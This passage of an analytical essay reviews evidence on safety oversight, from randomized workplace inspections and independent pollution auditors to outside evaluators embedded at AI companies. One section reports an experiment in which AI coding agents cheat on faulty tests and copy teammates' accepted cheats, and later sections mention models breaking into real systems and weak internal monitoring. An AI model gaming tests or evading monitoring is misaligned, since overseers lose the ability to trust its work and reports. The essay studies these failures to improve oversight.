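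In testimony to the US Congress, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine (2012) described other ways to misjudge safety measures. Inspectors often visit a workplace because someone has just been hurt there, which makes inspected workplaces look worse than others. Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year, with or without an inspection, so inspections can get credit for improvements they didn't cause. Members of one voluntary American safety programme have far fewer injuries than average, but a firm can join only if its injury rate is already below average. Comparisons between AI companies that sign voluntary codes and those that don't could mislead in the same way.

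Random assignment avoids most of these problems. If a lottery decides which workplaces get an inspection, the inspected and uninspected workplaces will be alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. If their injury rates later differ by more than chance would explain, the inspections probably caused the difference.

### Inspections by lottery

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly picked some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. In the study behind the testimony, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 others of similar size in the same industry and region. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of the firms' own logs, because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, which can make it look as if the inspection caused injuries.

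The inspected firms later had 9.4% fewer injuries a year, and their injury costs fell by 26%. The improvement lasted at least five years. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced jobs or sales or put firms out of business.

The agency chose the inspected firms by lottery, but the researchers had to choose the comparison firms themselves because they did not know which firms had been in the draw. The US Department of Labor therefore rated the study's evidence as "moderate" in a review. Levine had slightly overstated the study's design when he described it to Congress as a randomised trial, the "gold standard".

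The same three researchers later studied a federal programme in which a lottery assigned workplaces to both the inspection group and the comparison group. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes the results for 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates. Being chosen for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over four years, or by about 4% at the workplaces that inspectors visited. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time, so the result just missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. But within three years of the lottery, inspectors also visited 24% of the workplaces that had not been chosen, which probably hid part of the effect.

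*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) gave a higher estimate for the same programme, finding 9% fewer serious injuries over five years. The longer period may explain some of the difference. The *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* reports that two earlier meta-analyses also generally found that inspections improve safety.

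Inspections therefore seem to help modestly, and they are good value, since a federal inspection cost the agency about $3,400. But an AI company that made its procedures 9% safer would still have most of its original problem. These inspectors also worked for the government and could impose fines, whereas an internal reviewer often has to persuade the managers she is criticising.

How a company chooses what to inspect could matter as much as how often it inspects. Johnson and colleagues estimated that the federal agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where an inspection would help most. Choosing those with the most expected injuries would have prevented nearly as many. An AI company could likewise send its internal reviewers first to the teams that most often postpone required tests, instead of giving every team the same yearly visit.

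### Auditors who work for the companies they check

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. On paper, auditors needed new certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether different incentives would make the auditors more honest.

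The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants. About half the plants kept the old system. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the others and paid the auditor from a central fund. The fee was about $900, enough to do the work properly, whereas plants under the old system reported paying about $480 on average. Independent engineers then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more.

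Under the old system, auditors often made up their results. For one kind of air pollution, they reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors also placed 73% of plants just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, while the engineers found only 19% in that range. Across all the pollutants, auditors wrongly reported about 29% of readings as legal.

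The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), and the dirtiest plants improved most. Duflo and colleagues think the plants cleaned up because they expected the regulator to receive accurate reports. The regulator had real power over the plants and had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of them in the year before the experiment.

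Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, so the researchers could compare the same firm's reports under each. These firms reported higher pollution when the plant had not chosen or paid them. An AI company therefore can't guarantee an honest review just by hiring a reputable firm, because the same firm may report differently depending on who pays it and who can replace it.

The comparison with AI has limits, because Gujarat's auditors sold reports for less than an honest audit would cost, and nobody has shown that AI evaluators do anything similar. A more realistic worry is that a reviewer who hopes to be invited back will soften a criticism or leave out a doubtful case. METR's reviewers admitted that a related worry affected some of their drafting of the Hugging Face report.

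The researchers also made all the changes at once, so the trial can't show whether random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements or bonuses mattered most. They suspect the changes depend on one another. Higher fees alone would achieve little if a plant could still pay its auditor on the side, and repeat measurements would be a weak check if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to find work.

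AI developers could copy most of this by paying into a shared fund and letting an independent body assign reviewers at random. A second team could rerun a random fifth of the model tests. Finding enough reviewers would be harder, because Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and far fewer groups can evaluate a leading AI model. Repeating the work also can't easily verify some findings. A model test should give roughly the same score twice, but an engineer who tells one interviewer that she is afraid of her manager may not tell the next.

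### Feedback for supervisors

*Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety* (2002) describes the psychologist Dov Zohar's attempt to change how supervisors talk about safety. Researchers repeatedly asked workers about their latest conversation with their supervisor, and told the supervisor each week how often safety had come up. The supervisors' immediate bosses received the same figures and used them to tell supervisors that safety was a priority.

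*The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior* (Zohar and Luria, 2003) reports that the share of conversations that mentioned safety rose from 9% to an average of 58%. Minor injuries fell in the 18 groups whose supervisors received feedback and did not change in 18 comparison groups. This is the best evidence from Zohar's work that feedback prevents injuries, though only minor ones.

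Zohar and Luria then tried a similar method at an oil refinery and two food plants. Unsafe behaviour became rare at the refinery and one food plant but remained common at the other, which made milk products. Workers there were supposed to keep doors shut, but this meant stopping a cart or forklift twice at every doorway. At the end, they were still jamming the doors open about 40% of the time. None of the three sites had a comparison group, so other changes could explain the improvement. Still, encouragement plausibly works least well on the precautions that slow people down most. At an AI company, these might include a four-day rerun of a biology test just before a launch.

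Zohar and Polachek ran a stronger trial at a company that built large metal structures (*Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, 2014). They randomly split 26 supervisors into two equal groups. Students telephoned seven to nine workers from each team and asked how important safety, speed and teamwork had seemed to the supervisor in their last conversation. In two sessions of 30 to 45 minutes, held six weeks apart, supervisors in one group saw a bar chart of their team's answers and set themselves goals. The other supervisors got no feedback until the trial was over.

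| Measure | Feedback teams, before and after | Other teams, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of safety in the last conversation (1 to 3) | 1.84 → 2.78 | 1.68 → 1.89 |
| Importance of speed in the last conversation (1 to 3) | 2.27 → 1.41 | 2.38 → 2.32 |
| Safety climate (1 to 5) | 3.32 → 3.93 | 3.19 → 3.29 |
| Workers' ratings of their own safe behaviour (1 to 5) | 2.81 → 3.20 | 2.75 → 2.93 |
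| Outside auditors' safety scores (1 to 10) | 6.01 → 7.79 | 6.23 → 6.09 |

The auditors' scores are the most convincing evidence because the two auditors did not know which teams had received feedback. Workers might have given the answers they knew the company wanted, but that can't explain why the auditors found better protection against hazards such as fire and faulty equipment.

The trial did not measure injuries. One supervisor who was about to retire refused to take part, so the researchers swapped his team with one from the other group, which slightly weakened the randomisation. They also had to cancel a follow-up planned for a year later when the company changed owners, so nobody knows how long the improvement lasted. Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn (2018), in *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention*, note that most trials of this kind focus on supervisors.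 Their field experiment tested a broader programme on 520 healthcare employees in five organisations, and it also led to higher safety climate and behaviour scores than those of a comparison group.

This kind of feedback would cost an AI company very little. Each month, research managers could learn how often their engineers heard them mention a launch date and how often a safety requirement. It should work best where managers believe they have made safety a priority but their teams have heard otherwise. It would help less with executives who know they are putting the schedule first.

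### Cheating among AI agents

Software agents now do much of the coding at AI companies, and they learn from one another's work in ways a staff survey would miss. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether cheating spreads among them. Vaid, a Harvard Business School researcher, preregistered the experiments, fixing the design and predictions before collecting results.

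Each agent received a programming problem with a mistake in one of its tests, so correct code would fail. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to satisfy the test, and told them to stop and explain if they could not finish the task as specified. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

In other experiments, agents could read their teammates' code in a shared record that showed whether an automated check had accepted the code. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat that the check had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

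That contrast probably exaggerates the effect of copying. It seems to come from teams in which the agents produced the first cheats themselves, and 33% of agents in those teams cheated in the first round, when there was nothing to copy. Some problems may simply have been easier to cheat on. A team with such a problem would be more likely to have a cheat in its record and also more likely to cheat again. Experiments in which Vaid controlled what the record contained avoid this difficulty, and they still found large effects:

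| What the agents saw | Cheated | Comparison | Cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accepted cheat (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 96% | No accepted cheats | 44% |
| One accepted cheat (GPT-4.1) | 86% | No accepted cheats | 9% |
| One accepted cheat (GPT-5.6 Terra) | 58% | No accepted cheats | 17% |
| A cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% | A cheat still marked as accepted | 96% |
| An accepted cheat, with a warning from an honest agent | 82% | An unlabelled cheat, with the same warning | 20% |
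| A new problem, after an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation | 70% | A new problem, after an empty record | 32% |

The 44% in the first row is much higher than the 7% for agents working alone because those agents were given a sentence saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. That sentence raised cheating from 4 in 68 to 30 in 68, even with no teammate's cheat to copy. Vaid thinks acceptance works as a kind of permission. But agents can also learn from a cheat how to pass a test that legitimate code can't, which would explain why many copied cheats that were marked as rejected in the record. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw a cheat still cheated.

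The results differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another study in which an earlier one, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

If one agent takes a shortcut in a safety test and an automated check accepts it, the shortcut may enter the shared code, where hundreds of other agents can find it. A person who rejects it a week later doesn't undo the damage if the example is still there. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes tests that the agents can't see, and making sure honest agents' warnings reach the team before the code is accepted. Looking for these weaknesses is inward scanning, because the AI company designed the check and decided what the agents could read.

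All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so the results may not apply to other kinds of work. The habit of cheating also didn't always last. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated on the new problem, slightly more than the 32% in the comparison group. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

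Vaid tested AI agents, not people, so the experiments don't show that human employees behave this way. About 80% of the agents ran the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so a high rate of cheating among them is more like one person making the same choice hundreds of times than hundreds of people agreeing. The agents also had no careers to protect and no manager to ask. Vaid notes that people break rules more readily after seeing others do so, but that evidence comes from separate research. The agents' behaviour also differs from the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA. The engineers there thought they were following the rules, whereas every agent's instructions forbade the cheat.

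### A trial an AI company could run

The Gujarat experiment gives AI companies a strong reason to let someone else choose and pay their reviewers, and to check some of the reviewers' work. The case for routine inspections is also good, though they should not be expected to prevent most accidents. Feedback to managers is cheap enough to try, but the trials are small and provide little evidence about serious accidents. None of this research compared examining internal practices with monitoring outside threats at an AI company, so it can't show how a company should divide its effort between them.

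A large developer could begin by testing whether internal reviews help warnings get passed on. Suppose it plans to review how 60 teams handle safety problems. It could review 30 teams, chosen by lottery, in the first three months and the other 30 later. Every team would eventually be reviewed, so the company would give up only control over the order.

After the first round of reviews, a small unit that reports to the board would plant test warnings in all 60 teams. For example, it could ask a willing engineer to report that a biology test had allowed one attempt at each question instead of ten. The unit would measure how long the warning took to reach someone who could hold a release, then tell that person it was a drill. It could also record what the person had been about to do about the warning, since people can receive a warning quickly and still not act on it.

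Planting reports has a precedent. For *Paper Versus Practice*, Soltes (2020) made four inquiries about alleged misconduct to each of nearly 250 firms. According to *The Difficulty of Being Good*, an earlier version of the study, a fifth of the firms had some obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected telephone line, but most responded promptly once a report got through.

The company could also make half the warnings anonymous. The University of New Hampshire's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010) describes research in which corporate audit committee members found anonymous allegations of misconduct less credible than otherwise identical named ones. Those who chose to investigate set aside about $24,000 on average for an anonymous complaint and $40,000 for a named one, according to strategy+business. AI companies rely on anonymous channels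 to protect their staff, so they should find out whether their own managers take those reports less seriously.

Sixty teams would be enough to detect a large improvement. Suppose each team receives three warnings, and 40% of the warnings in unreviewed teams reach a decision-maker within two days. The trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 65% in reviewed teams, but only about a 20% chance of detecting an increase to 50%. Both estimates assume that warnings within a team have a correlation of 0.2. Finding no effect would therefore not show that the reviews were useless.

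Employees might start to treat real warnings as drills, so the company should announce the programme in advance, keep the drills infrequent and avoid the days before a launch. Nobody should lose a bonus over the results, or managers will put their effort into spotting the drills. Teams still waiting for a review may also improve after hearing about other teams' reviews, which would make the reviews look less effective than they are.

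Comparing inward with outward scanning would take a second experiment. The company could use the lottery to give every team two extra weeks, with half the teams examining their own procedures and the other half testing models. Each team would then decide whether to release a practice model with a hidden, harmless ability that stood in for a dangerous one. The company would count how many teams in each group held the model back, which requires both finding the ability and acting on it.

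The choice of hidden abilities could decide the result. Abilities that any competent test could find would favour teams that had improved how they pass on warnings, while abilities that took great skill to find would favour teams that had spent the time on testing. The company should therefore base the practice cases on its own past incidents and near misses, and have someone outside both groups choose them before the lottery.

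## What outside examiners have found inside the companies

A company that planted warnings in its own teams would also judge the results and decide who saw them. Large companies in finance and other industries try to limit this problem with internal auditors. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, which first appeared in 2023, AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett argues that the leading AI companies should do the same.

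### Managers, overseers and auditors

Schuett uses the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors. Managers form the first line and are responsible for the risks their work creates. Specialists in risk, security or compliance form the second line and advise and oversee the managers. Internal auditors form the third line. They check both groups and answer to the board.

In the invented case of the faulty biology script, the team leader is in the first line and the officer responsible for the safety framework is in the second. The officer did not know about the fault until an engineer reported it. An internal auditor could have compared a random sample of test scripts with the framework. If one script in ten was faulty, a sample of 20 would have had about an 88% chance of including at least one faulty script.

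Schuett expects internal auditors to find risk controls that don't work and to give directors a more accurate picture of the danger. Employees could also take complaints to the auditors, which would help at a company like Anthropic, where the officer who approves releases can also receive complaints about them.

He acknowledges that audits slow people down. This is a weak objection to checking 20 scripts, which might take an engineer a few days, but a better one to making every team document everything it does, since such paperwork left NASA's engineers less time for technical work.

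Senior managers can also gain undue influence over the auditors. An auditor who reports to the board may still depend on executives for her budget, her data and her next job at the company. The board can reduce this dependence by setting her pay and letting nobody else dismiss her, but that achieves little if the directors don't want to hear bad news.

An AI company's hardest problem in auditing itself is probably finding auditors with the expertise to recognise bad practices. Someone who can't read a test script can only check that a team filed it. People who can read it are scarce, and the company usually wants them to build or test models. It could lend test engineers to the audit team for a year, but they would then return to working for managers they had criticised.

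Even excellent internal auditors can't do much to reassure the public, because their reports go to the board and usually stay there.

### What a full outside audit would cover

Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to examine four kinds of risk: misuse of models, unintended behaviour by models, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. For each, auditors would check whether the company's claims are true and whether its practices meet its own policies, the law and the industry's best standards.

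To do this, they would need to see training processes, governance records, the insides of models and how the company allocates its computing power. They would also interview staff.

The proposal covers safety culture because danger comes from models, hardware and governance together, and testing only one of them can lead to the wrong conclusion about the whole system. For example, a monitor may pass every test but protect nobody if the person who receives its alerts always dismisses them.

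Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels", based on how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lowest, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge a particular system. At the next level, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at the organisation. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. Even an honest and skilful outside report published today could therefore be wrong because the company misled the people who wrote it.

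The paper also proposes that each finding lapse automatically when its assumptions stop being true. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs, and a new body would audit the auditors, as one does for accounting firms in the United States. People from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organisations that examine AI models, helped write the paper. These organisations could gain work if its proposals were adopted, which is a reason to examine its case for more auditing closely but not to dismiss it.

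### Whom the companies have let in

In 2025, the outside examiner METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report with access to internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that METR ran in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

The Hugging Face incident strengthened the case for letting outsiders examine more than a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the finished model could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, controls and norms as much as on the model. An outsider given only a model to test can't see those procedures, controls or norms.

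In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic was the first company to start giving outside evaluators employee-level access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive this access. The journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the six team members have company computers and desks and can use almost the same internal tools and systems as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

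A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The table compares them with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

| Examiner and company | What it examines | What can limit its public report |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and how it handles them | Narrow redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that OpenAI's tests missed | Redactions and delays |
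| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Redactions, and a rule on what employees say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well the company's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Redactions, and a ban on results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | It reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publishes some findings |

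NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) noted that OpenAI's terms are much tighter than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* agrees that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any request for more access. Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of examiners but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment.

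Transluce has some useful protections. It will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete findings, so at least some directors will know about any embarrassing result that OpenAI keeps from the public.

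### What the new terms leave out

Most of the outside examiners' work at OpenAI concerns models. Transluce's project comes closest to examining the company's own practices, because it assesses whether OpenAI's tests are any good. None of the four projects is designed to find out whether warnings reach people who can act on them or whether staff are afraid to object, which are the weaknesses that OpenAI's incident reports and former employees described.

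An examiner may still hear about such problems from employees but could have trouble publishing them. Apollo Research, quoted by Mowshowitz, says it can't publish what it learns in discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

This rule has a reasonable purpose, since an engineer may be mistaken or may be repeating hearsay about another team's work. It suits technical claims that Apollo can check in a log much better than findings about a company's culture. If eight engineers tell an examiner that they no longer report problems, their statements are the evidence, and the company would have to confirm its own failing before anyone could publish them. The reviewers who found that Boeing's staff didn't know where to take safety concerns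 relied heavily on interviews.

OpenAI could allow assessors to publish anonymous totals from their interviews, which would reveal no technical secrets.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models has a similar effect. OpenAI never planned to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. If Transluce found a model like it next month, the board committee would receive the result, but the public report could not include it.

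### METR's review of the August risk report

Anthropic's framework requires regular risk reports, and METR's review of one gives the clearest view so far of how a public report differs from the material behind it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the company's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers published it on 20 October but had agreed to do it before METR received employee-like access. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight".

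Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to cause harm covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company's safeguards would probably prevent many of the possible catastrophes. It also includes an assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own model, which is not an independent reviewer.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026. But the reviewers based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

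METR's agreement is less reassuring than it sounds because it rests mainly on the model's limited ability. Those limits are not a result of the company's caution, and Anthropic is working to remove them. When it trains a more capable model, this reason for agreement will weaken even if the company remains just as careful.

The doubt about methods also affects how much a verdict of "low risk" should change a reader's mind. To use invented numbers, suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's models pose a serious risk. If the company's methods correctly report a low risk 95% of the time but miss a serious one 60% of the time, a report of low risk should lower the reader's estimate to about 14%. If the methods missed a serious risk only 10% of the time, the estimate should fall below 3%. A reviewer can therefore accept a report's conclusion while thinking that the report does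 little to support it.

METR also saw examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led its reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The reviewers had no direct access to the monitoring systems, so they were judging from cases the company had chosen to describe, which may not be typical. Still, a company has little reason to invent evidence against its own safeguards.

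The redactions therefore made Anthropic look better than it was, though that may not have been the purpose. Details of how monitoring failed would help an attacker, so even an honest security officer will tend to remove the least flattering evidence. A company can correct for this, while giving attackers very little help, by adding a sentence to the public version such as "The examples we removed would lower your confidence in our monitoring."

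Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it, and did neither. It commented on the draft, and Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes to wording and method but kept their conclusions. Anthropic's own report had already listed some of the weaknesses, including that its models might have stronger covert abilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believed. Anthropic deserves credit for letting METR publish a critical review. But the veto meant readers relied on Anthropic's goodwill, and they can't know whether a company with the same right has ever blocked a review.

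### A miscounted answer and a factor of two

Outsiders had found problems in an earlier Anthropic report too. In May, METR (2026) published its review of the company's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the models. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to one question as a "no". METR thought the survey was weak evidence in any case, because of its small sample, framing and crude answer options.

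The miscounted answer favoured the conclusion that Anthropic wanted to reach, and the company's own checks had not caught it, though the mistake was small and nothing suggests it was deliberate. METR agreed that the risk was very low, relying on later evidence from its own tests and elsewhere. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report's evidence. METR expected Anthropic to correct the public version, and published separate reviews of the original and the planned revision so that readers could see what had changed.

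METR returned to the same subject in November with far more access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public and private versions of the August report also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic told the public the speedup was "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than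 "less than two".

The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not false. But it suggested the company had ruled out something it considered quite possible. A document check can't catch this because nothing in the public version looks wrong, so someone has to read both versions.

The public still can't judge most of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers speed up. That reason is believable, and arguably a good one for anyone who wants AI development to slow down. METR was free to share its main conclusions and published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. But it said much of the redacted evidence had several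 plausible interpretations, so other experts might well interpret it differently if they could see it.

### Problems found while getting ready for visitors

Preparing for an outside examination can itself uncover problems. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its hacking tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff found those transcripts in August while gathering material to share with METR, and discovered a fourth break-in, from January.

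The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It might eventually have found the fourth case without METR. But having to hand over records gives people a strong reason to check that the set is complete, which the company had not done in its first search.

Outsiders have also found weaknesses by testing safeguards directly. In March, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks testing parts of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and had discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported similar results from a three-week exercise at OpenAI, done with a Redwood Research employee. These results show that a few weeks of skilled outside work can find flaws that a company's own staff have missed. They don't show that either company was negligent, because any complicated system has flaws that an outsider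 will spot.

### Whether the examiners are independent enough

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that the company can't take away. He quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the standards that apply to accountants.

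The point about closeness is fair, and disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. But METR's reviews contain findings that would embarrass any company, which suggests it doesn't publish only what Anthropic wants to hear. Friendship is more likely to affect doubtful cases, where a reviewer must decide whether to mention a vague worry. Rotating the staff who work on each company would help, though few people have the skills. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports wider doubts about the state of the science and the independence of the field.

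The first scan in Anthropic's wider search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. Six people each reading one transcript a minute, eight hours a day, would need more than twelve years of working days to read them all. Outside examiners therefore have to rely on samples or use AI to read the transcripts. Anthropic used Claude, and an examiner who did the same would depend on the product being examined.

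Payment also ties examiners to the companies they examine. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the consulting firm Accenture would test Anthropic's models and safeguards, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic is paying Accenture while admitting that pooled or government funding would be better. The Gujarat trial supports that view, since auditors reported more pollution when the factories no longer chose or paid them. Accenture is too large to depend on one client's fees, but it also helps other businesses adopt AI, so it benefits when they trust the technology.

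Other examiners have weaker financial ties. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it has less need to please any one company. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz thinks its project looks a lot like contract work, and he cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a firm that might one day sell to OpenAI has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

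More outside access also brings security risks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public AI models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. An examiner who can see nearly everything inside an AI company is a tempting target for attackers. That is a good argument for making outsiders work on the company's own secure equipment, as Anthropic and OpenAI do.

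Gyges's objection about authority is the hardest to answer. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. A bank can't remove its examiners when it dislikes their findings, because the law gives them the right to be there and their agency has the power to act. METR can publish a warning, but it can't delay a release, and Anthropic can end the arrangement. Anthropic could reduce this weakness without waiting for a law by signing a contract for several years and agreeing in advance that, if it ends the access early, METR may publish what it was examining.
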